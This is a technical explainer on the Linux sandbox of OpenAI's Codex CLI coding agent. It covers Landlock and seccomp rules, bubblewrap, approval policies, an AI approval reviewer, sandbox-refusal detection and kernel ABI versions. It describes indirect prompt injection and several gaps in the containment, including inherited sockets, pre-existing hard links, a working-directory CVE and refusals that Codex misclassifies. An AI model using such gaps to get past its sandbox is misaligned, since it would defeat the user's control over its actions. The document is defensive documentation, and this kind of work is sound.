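# Landlock and seccomp in Codex CLI's Linux Sandbox

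## What are Landlock, seccomp and Codex CLI's Linux sandbox?

Codex CLI is a coding agent from OpenAI. A developer starts it in a terminal and describes a task. A language model in the cloud chooses each step, and the Codex program on the developer's machine carries it out by reading files, editing code and running shell commands. On Linux, the shell commands run in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what they can do.

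For a long time, the sandbox relied on two features of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to reach the disk or the network. Landlock limited where a command could write, and a seccomp filter blocked the requests that open network connections. In March 2026, OpenAI switched to another tool, bubblewrap, for enforcing the file rules and kept Landlock as an optional fallback. The seccomp filter runs in both setups.

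### Why an approval prompt is not enough

Codex runs by default with the permissions of a real user, so it can do everything the user can do, as Wiesen notes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. A mistaken command from the model can therefore wipe a home directory. Attackers can also try to steer the model. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, names indirect prompt injection as the primary threat to coding agents. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a repository, a pull request or a configuration file, and the model takes them for part of its task.

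The simplest safeguard is to ask the user to approve each command. Wiesen writes that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users there could either approve nearly every command, including reads, or switch to full access and give up oversight. NVIDIA warns that users who face constant prompts begin to approve risky actions without reviewing them. Even an attentive user sees only the command line. For example, `npm test` runs whatever test scripts the project contains, and those can start other programs that never appear in a prompt.

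Programs still have to be constrained after the user approves them, and a constraint is weak if programs can ignore it. OpenAI's first Windows prototype tried to cut off the network through settings that programs normally respect. It pointed the proxy variables at a dead address and put dummy versions of the SSH tools ahead of the real ones on the search path. This stopped much ordinary traffic, but Wiesen calls it advisory because a program could ignore the variables or open a connection directly. OpenAI replaced it with firewall rules. On Linux, the kernel can enforce such restrictions on a single command and everything it starts.

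The approval prompt is still useful because the kernel can check an operation but not its purpose. A connection that downloads a dependency looks much like one that uploads a stolen key. Codex blocks both by default and lets the user decide on exceptions. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex internally, says users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. NVIDIA's team wants a new approval each time an action breaks the isolation. This stricter rule interrupts the user more often, but a session-long approval covers commands the user has not yet seen.

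### The kernel concepts

A *process* is a running program, together with its memory and the user identity under which the kernel checks its requests. When one process starts another, the new one is its *child process*. Shell commands often start child processes. For example, a build tool starts compilers, and Git can start hooks, which are scripts that run at set moments such as a commit. A sandbox for an agent must restrict all of these descendants, and child processes inherit both Landlock restrictions and seccomp filters.

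A process can access the disk or the network only through *system calls*, which are requests to the kernel to do things such as open a file or create a socket. When the kernel opens a file, it returns a *file descriptor*, a small number that the process uses to refer to the open file in later calls. The kernel checks most file permissions when it opens a file, so a process that already has a descriptor can generally keep using it. A *socket* is an endpoint for exchanging data with another process, across a network or on the same machine, and processes also refer to sockets by file descriptors.

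A *Linux security module* is a part of the kernel that runs its own checks just before the kernel grants an operation. These checks can only further restrict what ordinary file permissions allow. Older modules such as SELinux and AppArmor enforce a policy that an administrator writes for the whole system.

A *container* is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a separate view of the machine, with its own file tree, process list and network. The kernel isolates each of these resources with a *namespace*. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* notes that containers share the host's kernel, whereas each microVM (a small, fast-starting virtual machine) has its own. OpenAI chose neither for local work because, as its *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains, a developer's laptop is often a hand-made environment that is hard to reproduce elsewhere. Codex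 instead constrains commands in the existing environment.

Bubblewrap is a small tool that uses namespaces, which containers also use, to give one command its own view of the file system, in which most directories can be read-only. To do this without administrator rights, it normally relies on a *user namespace*, a kernel feature that gives an ordinary process administrator-like powers only inside an isolated context.

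The last concept is *no_new_privs*, a flag that a process can set on itself but never clear. Some programs, such as `sudo`, run with administrator rights no matter who starts them. Once a process sets the flag, which its child processes inherit, the kernel starts such programs without the extra rights. An ordinary process must set the flag before it can apply a Landlock ruleset or a seccomp filter to itself. Otherwise, a user could start a privileged program under a restriction that makes it misbehave, for instance by making a security step fail silently.

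### Landlock and seccomp filters

Landlock is a Linux security module, in the kernel since Linux 5.13 (2021), that lets an ordinary process restrict itself and its children without an administrator. The process first creates a *ruleset* listing the kinds of action to deny by default, called *handled accesses*. It then adds rules that allow some of those actions beneath particular directories, and finally enforces the ruleset on itself.

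A Landlock ruleset can, for example, allow writing only beneath `/home/ana/project` and `/tmp`. A process under this ruleset can change `/home/ana/project/main.py`, but trying to open `/home/ana/.bashrc` for writing fails with a permission error, even though Ana owns the file and the process runs as Ana. The process and its children can add further limits but cannot loosen existing ones. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox for agents that also relies on Landlock on Linux, with limits that last for the life of the process.

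A *seccomp filter* is a small program that a process gives to the kernel, which runs it at each system call. The filter receives the call's number and the raw values of its arguments. Its result determines whether the kernel allows the call, makes it fail with an error, or kills the process. A filter can enforce a rule such as "no new network sockets", but not "write only in this folder", because a file's path is passed to the kernel as a memory address and the filter cannot read the memory at that address.

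Codex's original design therefore used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict system calls and, through them, network access. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025), published in November 2025, before the default changed, describes the same division.

Because these limits are permanent, Codex cannot put them on its own process, which must stay online to reach the model. Instead, it starts a separate program, the *sandbox helper* `codex-linux-sandbox`, which applies the restrictions and then starts the command.

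### The three sandbox modes

Users meet all this as a choice of mode. OpenAI's *Sandbox* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, both in their versions of May 2026, set out the following:

| Mode | Files | Network for commands |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Codex can read files; edits and commands need approval | Off |
| `workspace-write` | Codex can read files and write in the workspace | Off, unless the user turns it on |
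| `danger-full-access` | No sandbox limits | Open |

The workspace is the current directory plus temporary directories such as `/tmp`. Users can add other *writable roots*, directories where the policy lets commands change files. On launch, Codex recommends `workspace-write` with approval on request if the folder is under version control, and `read-only` otherwise. Depending on the set-up, it may stay in `read-only` until the user marks the directory as trusted.

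In `workspace-write` mode, the `.git` directory inside a writable root is read-only, as are `.codex` and `.agents` where they exist, along with everything beneath them. OpenAI protects these directories to stop commands from rewriting Codex's configuration or planting a Git hook. NVIDIA's team lists the same protection as a mandatory control because hooks and similar files often run later, outside any sandbox.

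By default, commands can read almost any file that the user can read, because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings all over the machine. OpenAI acknowledges that this may include files containing API keys. The default block on network access therefore matters, because it stops a command that has read a key from uploading it directly. If a user sets `network_access = true` in `workspace-write` and changes nothing else, outbound connections are unrestricted. A separate feature, `network_proxy`, can then limit traffic to listed domains, but it is off by default. Codex's web search has its own setting and by default uses an index of pages that OpenAI maintains, so a session with network access off can still bring in text written by strangers. OpenAI advises treating search results as untrusted.

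The sandbox mode is independent of the *approval policy*, which determines when Codex must ask for approval. Under `on-request`, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Under `never`, it does not ask, but the sandbox still applies, so in `workspace-write` a command that tries to write outside the writable directories fails. Only `danger-full-access` together with `never` removes both controls. The May pages also list `untrusted`, under which Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that OpenAI retired this policy in version 0.149.0, on 20 August 2026. Vaughan cites another blog for this, though he also gives the pull request number.

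Users can also write rules that let commands with a given prefix run outside the sandbox without a prompt. OpenAI's internal configuration does this for commands that read GitHub pull requests. Such a rule exempts every matching command from the kernel's limits, so it needs more care than a single approval.

Since these pages were published, OpenAI has moved towards *permission profiles*, named sets of file and network limits. *Inside the Codex sandbox*, of November 2026, describes the built-in `:workspace` profile, which is much the same as `workspace-write`. It allows broad read access and writing in the workspace, but protects `.git` and `.codex` and blocks network access.

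### What runs on Linux today

Bubblewrap has been the default for file rules since pull request 13996, dated 11 March 2026 in OpenAI's *refactor* commit, which left `use_legacy_landlock` as the only override. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), the helper's README as of 24 April, when bubblewrap is active the helper sets no_new_privs and applies the seccomp network filter, and it also puts the command in a separate network namespace if the policy restricts the network without a proxy. Codex uses Landlock only if the user turns on *legacy Landlock mode* by setting `features.use_legacy_landlock = true`. Even then, it uses Landlock only for policies that the older permission model can express, and bubblewrap for finer ones. OpenAI has described switching to Landlock globally as weakening the default sandbox.

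The README still listed the Landlock fallback on 28 April 2026. That is the latest evidence for the option, and a later release may have dropped it. OpenAI's May documentation gives `bwrap` (bubblewrap's command name) plus seccomp as the Linux default. Brethof AI's *Codex CLI review*, which covers version 0.162.1 as of 15 October 2026, confirms that commands still run in a Linux sandbox by default but does not name the layers.

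Other descriptions disagree. Vaughan (2026) lists bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp side by side in a July article, but mentions only Landlock and seccomp in an August one. OpenAI's code history and documentation deserve more trust here. Part of the confusion may come from Codex's command names, because `codex sandbox landlock` is still an alias for the Linux sandbox test command, although bubblewrap now restricts file access by default.

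## What happens when Codex runs a command in the Linux sandbox?

Suppose a user in `workspace-write` mode asks Codex to fix a bug, and the model requests `npm test` to check the fix. Codex puts the command in a record with the working directory, a time limit and the environment variables. Under the `on-request` approval policy, Codex then starts the tests without asking the user for approval, because they will run inside the sandbox.

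The first program Codex starts is the sandbox helper, not `npm`. This arrangement dates from pull request 1086, OpenAI's *fix* of 23 May 2025.

### One executable, two roles

Codex starts its sandbox helper by running its own executable again with `codex-linux-sandbox` as arg0, the first argument. By convention, arg0 is the program's name, but Linux programs pass it separately from the path of the file to run, and the kernel does not check that the two match. The new process checks arg0 before it does anything else. If arg0 is `codex-linux-sandbox`, the process runs the helper's code instead of starting the agent. Otherwise, it starts Codex as usual.

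OpenAI chose this technique so that it could ship the Rust version of Codex as a single file. The older Node.js version came with a separate helper executable, built from the same code.

In the May 2025 code, Codex passes the sandbox policy to the helper as command-line options, followed by `--` and the command. The `--` keeps the helper from treating the command's options as its own. Codex also connects the command's standard input to an empty source, because some tools would otherwise wait forever for input. If the policy blocks the network, Codex sets the variable `CODEX_SANDBOX_NETWORK_DISABLED`. Programs can read this variable to find out that they are offline, but the variable itself doesn't block network access.

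### What the helper replaced

Before pull request 1086, Codex created a new *thread* for each command. A process can have several threads, which run at the same time and share its memory, and each can apply Landlock and seccomp to itself alone. The new thread restricted itself and then started the command, which inherited the restrictions. Codex's other threads could still communicate with the model.

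This worked, but macOS already used a separate program, `sandbox-exec`, so OpenAI had to maintain two quite different ways of starting a command. The Linux method also caused trouble with environment variables. When Codex cleared the environment before starting a command from the restricted thread, it got a permission error that the developers had not fully explained. Their workaround changed variables one at a time and left any variable Codex had not listed unchanged. A command could therefore receive variables that Codex meant to withhold, and environment variables often hold API keys.

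When Codex runs a command through the helper, it clears the environment and passes on only the variables it has chosen. The helper applies its limits while it still has only one thread, so they cover the whole process.

### The order of steps with Landlock

In legacy Landlock mode, the default set-up until March 2026, the helper takes four steps:

1. It sets no_new_privs on itself.
2. It installs the seccomp filter, if the policy restricts the network.
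3. It builds a Landlock ruleset that allows writing only in the writable roots and `/dev/null`, and enforces it on itself, if the policy restricts writing.
4. It replaces itself with the command.

The flag comes first because the kernel requires it for both the filter and the ruleset. The May 2025 code set the flag only through the Landlock library. In pull request 9250, of 14 January 2026, OpenAI began setting it first to avoid permission errors caused by the order of the steps. The filter can be installed before the ruleset because it blocks only the calls on its list, which doesn't include Landlock's calls.

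If a step fails, the helper stops with an error and `npm test` never starts. The same happens if the kernel can enforce none of the ruleset.

Finally, the helper calls `execvp`, which replaces the helper's code with `npm` in the same process. The process keeps its ID and its restrictions. When the tests finish, Codex gets `npm`'s exit code directly.

### Why the limits reach every child and stay

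The kernel stores the flag, the filter and the ruleset in its own records about a process, where the process cannot edit them. It copies them to any child the process starts, and loading a new program does not clear them. So when `npm` starts a shell, the shell starts Node.js and Node.js starts several test workers, all of these processes have the same limits as the helper. A worker that detaches and keeps running after `npm` exits also has them.

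Linux has no system call that removes a seccomp filter or a Landlock ruleset. A process may be able to add another one, but the kernel then applies both. An action must pass every Landlock ruleset that restricts it, and where several seccomp filters give different results, the kernel follows the strictest. A test script therefore couldn't loosen its restrictions by installing a more permissive ruleset.

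Child processes can also inherit open file descriptors, which can weaken the sandbox because a rule against opening new connections does not close existing ones. In August 2025, OpenAI allowed commands to use one more call for receiving data, reasoning that they could not open new sockets. The developer who made the change said someone should still check whether a command could inherit an open socket.

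### The order of steps with bubblewrap

OpenAI added bubblewrap behind a feature flag on 4 February 2026, in pull request 9938, five weeks before making it the default. With bubblewrap, the helper runs twice:

1. Codex starts the helper under its special arg0, as before.
2. The helper starts bubblewrap, which sets up the command's view of the file system, a separate process list and, if the policy blocks the network, a network namespace.
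3. Inside this environment, bubblewrap starts the helper again, with the option `--apply-seccomp-then-exec`.
4. This inner helper sets no_new_privs, installs the seccomp filter and replaces itself with `npm test`.

The inner helper also needs the right arg0, which newer versions of bubblewrap can set with the `--argv0` option. For older versions, OpenAI added a fallback that starts the inner helper through a path whose file name selects the helper role.

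According to OpenAI, by late April 2026 the helper used the first `bwrap` on the user's search path outside the current directory. Skipping the current directory matters because the helper starts `bwrap` before any sandbox exists. Without this exclusion, if the search path included the project folder, Codex might run a malicious program named `bwrap` from the repository with the user's full permissions.

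The helper waits until step 4 to set no_new_privs because setting it earlier would break bubblewrap on some systems. Where ordinary users cannot create namespaces, administrators often install bubblewrap as a *setuid* program, which runs with administrator rights, as `sudo` does. If the outer helper set the flag, the kernel would start bubblewrap with only the user's rights, and bubblewrap could not build the environment. This explanation comes from a comment in *zerobox-linux-sandbox*, a third-party package whose May 2026 version includes Codex's later code. Many installations depend on setuid, according to the same comment.

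Codex also has to install its seccomp filter after bubblewrap sets up the new network namespace, because bubblewrap configures the kernel's networking through a type of socket that the filter blocks. When Codex sends a command's traffic through a proxy, the helper first builds a bridge to the proxy using Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. It then installs a filter that stops the command from opening Unix sockets of its own, according to OpenAI's March 2026 README for the helper.

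In the *zerobox-linux-sandbox* code, the helper installs no filter and does not set no_new_privs if the policy allows full network access and no managed proxy is in use. Bubblewrap sets no_new_privs itself once it is running, so the command still cannot gain rights through `sudo`, but it runs without the filter's restrictions. OpenAI's README, however, suggests that the helper always installs a filter when bubblewrap is active.

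### How Codex recognises a refusal

When the kernel blocks an action, it returns an error to the program that tried it. The program may print a message and stop, try something else, or ignore the error and continue. Codex receives only the exit code and the output, so it has to guess whether the sandbox caused a failure.

Codex's early guess was crude. It treated every failed command as a possible refusal unless the exit code was 127, which means that the shell could not find the command. A test run with one broken test would have counted. Pull request 4874, entitled *bug* and written in the autumn of 2025, when Landlock was still the default, introduced a narrower check:

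- A command that exits with 0 has succeeded, whatever it printed.
- Exit codes 2, 126 and 127 do not count as refusals, because shells use them for ordinary mistakes such as a missing command.
- For any other code, Codex searches the output, ignoring upper and lower case, for "operation not permitted", "permission denied", "read-only file system", "seccomp", "sandbox" or "landlock".
- Without a match, Codex still reports a refusal if the exit code shows that the signal SIGSYS killed the command. The kernel sends this signal when a seccomp filter kills a process.

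The first three phrases match the kernel's error messages. Landlock usually produces "permission denied" when it blocks a write. Codex's seccomp filter produces "operation not permitted", and bubblewrap's read-only directories produce "read-only file system". The SIGSYS check is mostly a precaution, since Codex's filter returns an error instead of killing the process.

In a comment beside the check, OpenAI's developers admit that they have no "fully deterministic way" to tell whether the sandbox caused a failure. If `npm test` fails because of a real bug and one of the tests has "sandbox" in its name, Codex will wrongly attribute the failure to the sandbox. If the sandbox stops a test from reaching a server and the test prints only "could not resolve host", Codex will treat this as an ordinary failure. The second kind of mistake does less harm than it might, because the model also receives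 the output and can work out the cause.

### When Codex asks to run the command without the sandbox

The approval policy determines what Codex does after a refusal. Under `on-failure`, Codex ran each command in the sandbox first and, if the sandbox seemed to have stopped it, asked the user whether to run it again without the sandbox. If Codex wrongly blamed the sandbox for a failure, it offered to remove the sandbox for no reason. OpenAI deprecated the policy in February 2026. Hurd (2026) wrote in *chore(core) Deprecate approval_policy* that it generally performs worse than `on-request`.

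Under `never`, Codex does not offer a retry. Pull request 5525 extended this to `on-request` in late 2025. Soon afterwards, pull request 5908 made Codex return the original output after a refusal instead of a short message drawn from it, which gives the model more information.

Under `on-request`, the model therefore initiates requests for more access. If the output shows that `npm test` needed a package from the internet, for instance, the model can resend the command with a short justification, marked to run outside the sandbox, and Codex asks the user to approve it. The model can also do this on the first attempt if it expects the sandbox to interfere. Under `never`, the model has to find another way within the limits or report that it could not finish.

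If the user sets `approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"`, which OpenAI described in May 2026, Codex sends eligible approval requests to a second AI agent. This reviewer looks for signs that an action would leak data, search for credentials, permanently weaken security or destroy something. It rejects actions that it rates as critical risks, and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation. If the review crashes or times out, the action does not run. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without this review. Automatic review means fewer prompts for the user, but the model can misjudge a request, and the kernel does not check its decision.

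Once a user or the reviewer approves a run outside the sandbox, Codex starts the command without the helper. `npm test` and every program it starts then have all the user's permissions, even if the tests needed only one download. The command also restarts from the beginning, so anything it did before the refusal may happen twice.

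## How does Landlock decide whether a command may change a file?

In legacy Landlock mode, the default until March 2026, whenever `npm test` tries to open, create, move or delete a file, the kernel checks the attempt against the ruleset that the sandbox helper has enforced.

### The three system calls

A program sets up Landlock with three system calls, which *landlock(7)*, the Linux manual page on the subject, lists in the order of their use:

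- `landlock_create_ruleset` creates a ruleset. The program passes the list of handled accesses, and the kernel returns a file descriptor for the new, still empty ruleset.
- `landlock_add_rule` adds one rule, which consists of a directory and the rights that the rule allows there and on everything beneath. A rule can also point to a single file.
- `landlock_restrict_self` enforces the ruleset on the calling thread.

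The program has to list the handled accesses because newer kernels can restrict more kinds of action than older ones. *Landlock*, the kernel's own guide to the feature (Salaün, 2026), explains that a system update must not make sandboxes stricter, since this could break applications. If the kernel denied every kind of action it could restrict, each newly added kind would start to fail in programs written before it existed.

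A rule identifies its directory by an open file descriptor rather than a path string, so the kernel attaches the rule to the directory itself. The rule still applies if someone renames the directory.

### How the kernel checks a request

Landlock divides file operations into *rights*. As of the fifth Landlock ABI version, which is the one Codex's rules refer to, there are 16 of them. The kernel's names for them all begin with `LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_`, left out here:

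| Purpose | Rights |
|---|---|
| Reading and running | `READ_FILE`, `READ_DIR`, `EXECUTE` |
| Changing a file's contents | `WRITE_FILE`, `TRUNCATE` |
| Creating | `MAKE_REG` (regular files), `MAKE_DIR`, `MAKE_SYM`, `MAKE_SOCK`, `MAKE_FIFO`, `MAKE_CHAR`, `MAKE_BLOCK` |
| Deleting or renaming | `REMOVE_FILE`, `REMOVE_DIR` |
| Moving or linking between directories | `REFER` |
| Sending control commands to devices | `IOCTL_DEV` |

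Many operations require more than one right. Overwriting a file usually requires both `WRITE_FILE` and `TRUNCATE`, the right to cut a file short, because most programs empty the old file before writing the new contents.

Creating or deleting a file changes its directory's list of names, so the kernel checks that directory for the right to create or delete. A rule on `/home/ana/project` therefore lets a command delete everything in the project, but not the project directory itself, because its name is listed in `/home/ana`.

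For a process with one ruleset, the check works like this:

1. The kernel determines which rights the operation needs.
2. It ignores those that the ruleset does not handle.
3. It starts at the file, or at the containing directory for a creation or deletion, and goes up through each parent directory to `/`. Wherever it finds a rule, it ticks off the rights which that rule allows.
4. If it has ticked off all the remaining rights, the ruleset permits the operation. Otherwise the operation fails, usually with the error `EACCES`, which programs print as "permission denied".

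Put as a formula, with *A* for the rights an operation needs, *H* for the handled accesses and *R(d)* for the rights that a rule allows on *d*, the ruleset permits the operation if

*A* ∩ *H* ⊆ ⋃ *R(d)*, over every *d* on the path up to `/`.

Because this formula takes a union, rules can only add rights. A rule on a subdirectory cannot take away what a rule higher up has allowed, and the order in which a program adds its rules makes no difference. Landlock has no rule that means "everything here except this folder", so Codex's ruleset could not make `.git` read-only inside a writable project.

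Landlock checks the path of the file the kernel reaches after following any symbolic links. If a project contains a symbolic link to `/home/ana/.bashrc`, the check starts at `.bashrc` in the home directory, so a rule on the project does not apply.

When a process opens a file, the kernel also determines whether the process may shorten the file through the new descriptor. Salaün notes that a process can therefore hold two descriptors for the same file with different rights, if it opened one before enforcing the ruleset and the other afterwards.

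The result depends on the directories above a file, so a process that could rearrange the directory tree could change it. To prevent this, the kernel refuses `mount` and `pivot_root` calls from any process with Landlock file restrictions. Mounts that already exist still affect the result. A *bind mount* makes a directory appear at a second place in the tree. If an administrator has bind-mounted `/srv/data` at `/home/ana/project/data`, a command can change those files through the project path but not through `/srv/data`, because only the first path passes through the project on the way up to `/`.

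### How stacked rulesets combine

Each additional ruleset that a restricted process enforces on itself adds another *layer*. The kernel checks each layer separately and allows the operation only if every layer permits it.

Suppose Codex starts a test runner with a ruleset that allows writing in `/home/ana/project`. The runner then adds its own ruleset, which allows writing only in `/home/ana/project/build` and `/home/ana/reports`. A test can now write to `build` because both rulesets allow it. It cannot write to the project's `src` directory because the runner's ruleset does not allow it, and it cannot write to `reports` because Codex's ruleset does not.

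One matching rule is enough for a layer to allow a change, but every layer must allow it. Programs from different authors can therefore restrict themselves without knowing about each other. For example, the test runner does not have to find out what Codex has already blocked.

The kernel allows a process at most 16 layers. If a process that already has 16 tries to add another, `landlock_restrict_self` fails with the error `E2BIG`, and the existing layers stay in force. Salaün advises programs that start other programs, such as shells and container managers, to build their rulesets carefully and only once. Codex adds one layer per command, and the layers do not accumulate over a session because the main Codex process stays unrestricted. If a user ran Codex inside enough nested Landlock sandboxes to reach the limit, the helper's call would fail and the command would not start.

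### Codex's legacy rules, line by line

Codex builds its ruleset in a short function of the sandbox helper. These are its steps in pull request 9300, of 15 January 2026, when Landlock was still the default:

1. `ABI::V5` selects the fifth Landlock ABI version, and with it the 16 rights in the table above.
2. `AccessFs::from_all` collects all 16 into a set named `access_rw`. `AccessFs::from_read` puts `READ_FILE`, `READ_DIR` and `EXECUTE` into a set named `access_ro`.
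3. `CompatLevel::BestEffort` turns on best-effort mode, in which the Landlock library drops any right that the running kernel does not know.
4. `handle_access(access_rw)` makes all 16 rights handled accesses. If Codex added no rules after this line, the command could not even read a file.
5. The first rule allows `access_ro` on `/`, so commands can read and run files anywhere that ordinary permissions let them.
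6. The second rule allows `access_rw` on `/dev/null`, the device that discards whatever a program writes to it. Shell scripts send unwanted output there all the time and would fail without this rule.
7. `set_no_new_privs(true)` asks the library to set the no_new_privs flag, which the helper has already set by this point.
8. If the policy has writable roots, Codex adds one rule for each, allowing `access_rw`.
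9. `restrict_self` enforces the ruleset. If the library reports that the kernel has enforced none of it, the function returns an error.

In steps 4 and 5, Codex handles the three reading rights and then allows them everywhere, so its ruleset never stops a command from reading a file. A comment in the same code marks restricted reading as work still to do.

In `read-only` mode, the list of writable roots is empty, so step 8 adds nothing. A command the user has approved to run in this mode can open only `/dev/null` for writing. It cannot create temporary files, which many build tools do silently.

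Salaün instead recommends attaching rights as far down the directory tree as possible, for example read access to `~/doc` and write access to `~/tmp` rather than read access to the whole home directory. This keeps the readable set small and makes a directory's rights independent of where it sits. Codex departs from this advice by allowing reading from `/` down. It does keep each writable root's rights independent of location, since the rule for each root includes reading as well as writing.

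The rules for writing can also block ordinary programs. Python's `multiprocessing` module, which spreads work over several processes, uses locks that Linux stores as files in `/dev/shm`, a directory held in memory. Codex's ruleset does not allow writing there, so programs that use these locks fail unless the user makes `/dev/shm` a writable root. OpenAI does not make it writable by default because it considers write access to the directory somewhat risky. The user's other programs share memory through files there, and a command that can write to those files could alter their data.

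### Five operations in one project

Suppose Ana starts Codex in `/home/ana/project` in `workspace-write` mode. She also wants Codex to edit a library in `/home/ana/lib`, so she lists that directory under `sandbox_workspace_write.writable_roots` in Codex's settings file, `config.toml`. Her kernel supports all 16 rights, and her home directory is on a single file system. In legacy Landlock mode, the helper gives the kernel rules for `/`, `/dev/null`, `/home/ana/project`, `/home/ana/lib` and the temporary directory `/tmp`.

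| Operation | Rights needed | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite `/home/ana/project/main.py` | `WRITE_FILE`, `TRUNCATE` | The rule on `/home/ana/project` allows both | Allowed |
| Append a line to `/home/ana/.bashrc` | `WRITE_FILE` | Only the rule on `/` applies, and it does not allow writing | Refused with `EACCES` |
| Read `/home/ana/notes.txt` | `READ_FILE` | The rule on `/` allows it | Allowed |
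| Move `/home/ana/lib/util.py` into the project | `REFER` on both directories, `REMOVE_FILE` on the old one, `MAKE_REG` on the new one | The rules on the two writable roots allow all of these, and the file gains no rights | Allowed |
| Create a hard link to `/home/ana/.bashrc` in the project | `REFER` on both directories, `MAKE_REG` on the new one | No rule allows `REFER` on `/home/ana`, and the file would gain rights | Refused with `EXDEV` |

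The second row shows how the kernel climbs the directory tree. `.bashrc` is a script that the shell runs whenever Ana opens a terminal, so a malicious line there would later run outside the sandbox. To append to it, a command must open it for writing. The kernel finds no rule on the file, on `/home/ana` or on `/home`. At `/`, it finds a rule that allows only reading and running, so `WRITE_FILE` is still missing. The kernel never reaches the rule on the project, because the project lies beside the file in the tree.

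An editor that replaces files instead of overwriting them also fails on `.bashrc`, but at a different step. It first tries to create a temporary file in the same directory for the new version, and the kernel refuses because no rule allows `MAKE_REG` on `/home/ana`.

### Why moves and links need the `REFER` right

A command's rights over a file depend on where the file is, so a command that could move files freely could give itself new rights over them. A *hard link*, for example, is a second name for an existing file, and a change made through one name appears under the other. If a command could link `.bashrc` into the project, the project's rule would let it open the file under its new name and rewrite the shell's start-up script.

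The first version of Landlock avoided this by refusing every move or link from one directory to another. This was safe but awkward, since on such kernels a command cannot even move a file between two folders of the same project. The second version added `REFER`, which allows such operations under conditions that Salaün's guide and the manual page both state:

- Both directories must have the `REFER` right.
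- The new directory must have the `MAKE` right for that type of file. For a move, the old directory must also have the `REMOVE` right.
- The file must not have more rights in its new place than it had in the old one.

Ana's `util.py` meets all three conditions because a file has the full 16 rights in either writable root. A move from the project to `/home/ana` fails because no rule allows a command to create files there. A move from `/home/ana` to the project fails because no rule allows the command to remove the original.

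Renaming a file within its own directory does not need `REFER`, because the directories above the file stay the same.

The kernel returns `EACCES` if a `MAKE` or `REMOVE` right is missing. If the only problem is that the file would gain rights, it returns `EXDEV`, the error programs normally get when they try to move a file to another disk. Tools such as `mv` respond to `EXDEV` by copying the file and deleting the original, so they can often still succeed. `ln` has no such fallback and prints "invalid cross-device link". That message contains none of the phrases Codex looks for to guess whether the sandbox caused a failure, so Codex would treat the refused hard link as an ordinary error.

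A command can still copy a file into the project, since reading is allowed everywhere. The copy is a separate file, so changing it doesn't change the original.

`REFER` is the only one of the 16 rights that every ruleset denies by default, even if the ruleset does not list it as a handled access, so *H* in the formula above always contains `REFER`. This keeps rulesets written for Landlock's first version as strict as their authors expected. It can also unexpectedly restrict programs that run inside Codex's sandbox. For example, if Ana's test runner adds a layer that handles only network access, its tests can no longer move files between directories, although Codex's own layer would allow it.

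The right covers only the creation of links. If the project already contains a hard link to a file elsewhere, the kernel checks the path through the project and allows the write. For example, the package manager pnpm can fill a project with hard links to a shared store in the user's home directory, and a command that edits one of those files also changes it in the store.

The kernel's own check also had a bug, listed by Salaün among the corrected errors, that let a process widen its rights through moves or links if someone had moved a directory out of the part of the tree that a bind mount covers. Newer kernels check the rights on both sides of such a mount.

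### What OpenAI's tests check

In pull request 1086 (May 2025), OpenAI moved its Linux sandbox tests into a file that runs the real helper program instead of calling its functions directly. These tests cover every step from the policy Codex gives the helper to the kernel's response.

One sandbox test runs a Python program that needs a `multiprocessing` lock. On Linux, the test lists `/dev/shm` as a writable root and checks that the lock works. It guards against a sandbox that blocks too much, since a single missing rule can stop a common library from working.

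By March 2026, the file `landlock.rs` in the helper's test suite also contained tests for bubblewrap. One makes a directory writable, blocks a subdirectory and checks that a command fails when it tries to use a file there. Another reopens a folder inside the blocked part and checks that a command can write a note there and read it back. A Landlock ruleset with a rule on the outer directory could not pass the first test, because Landlock rules only add rights. The tests are skipped on machines where bubblewrap cannot run, so a successful run there does not show whether these cases work.

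### Where the writable roots come from

The kernel enforces the list of directories it receives, even if the list doesn't match what the user intended. The helper calculates the list from the sandbox policy and a working directory, so an error in that calculation can weaken the protection. In Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, a bug could make Codex treat a working directory generated by the model as the writable root, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session, according to *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

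Landlock could not catch this mistake because the rule for the wrong directory was as valid to the kernel as any other. OSV's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), a copy of the GitHub advisory published on 19 September 2025, rates the severity 8.6 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) adds that the bug did not affect the block on network access and that version 0.39.0 validates the boundary before Codex uses it in the sandbox policy.

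Even without a bug, a user can choose too wide a boundary. If Ana starts Codex in `/home/ana` and allows it to write there, her home directory becomes the writable root, and the kernel lets a command append to `.bashrc`.

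## Which kernel version gives which Landlock protection?

In legacy Landlock mode, the sandbox helper requests the same ruleset on every machine, but the running kernel determines how much of it takes effect. Landlock began in 2021 with 13 file rights and has gained features every year since. Each kernel reports the version of its Landlock ABI (application binary interface, the agreement between a kernel and the programs that call it). The version starts at 1 and rises as features are added. A program gets it by calling `landlock_create_ruleset` with a special flag instead of a list of handled accesses.

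Since March 2026, the version has mattered for Codex's file rules only in legacy Landlock mode, because bubblewrap does not depend on it.

### The twelve versions

| ABI | What the version added | First Linux release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 file rights for reading, running, writing, creating and deleting | 5.13 |
| 2 | Control over moving and linking files between directories (`REFER`) | 5.19 |
| 3 | Control over truncation, which means shortening a file (`TRUNCATE`) | 6.2 |
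| 4 | Limits on TCP ports | 6.7 |
| 5 | Control over device commands, or *ioctl* calls (`IOCTL_DEV`) | 6.10 |
| 6 | Limits on signals and on abstract Unix sockets, which have a name but no file | 6.12 |
| 7 | Choice of which refusals the kernel logs | 6.15 |
| 8 | Enforcement on all threads of a process at once | 7.0 |
| 9 | Limits on Unix sockets that have a path in the file system | 7.1 |
| 10 | Limits on UDP ports | 7.2 |
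| 11 | An option to set no_new_privs in the same call that enforces the ruleset | 7.3 |
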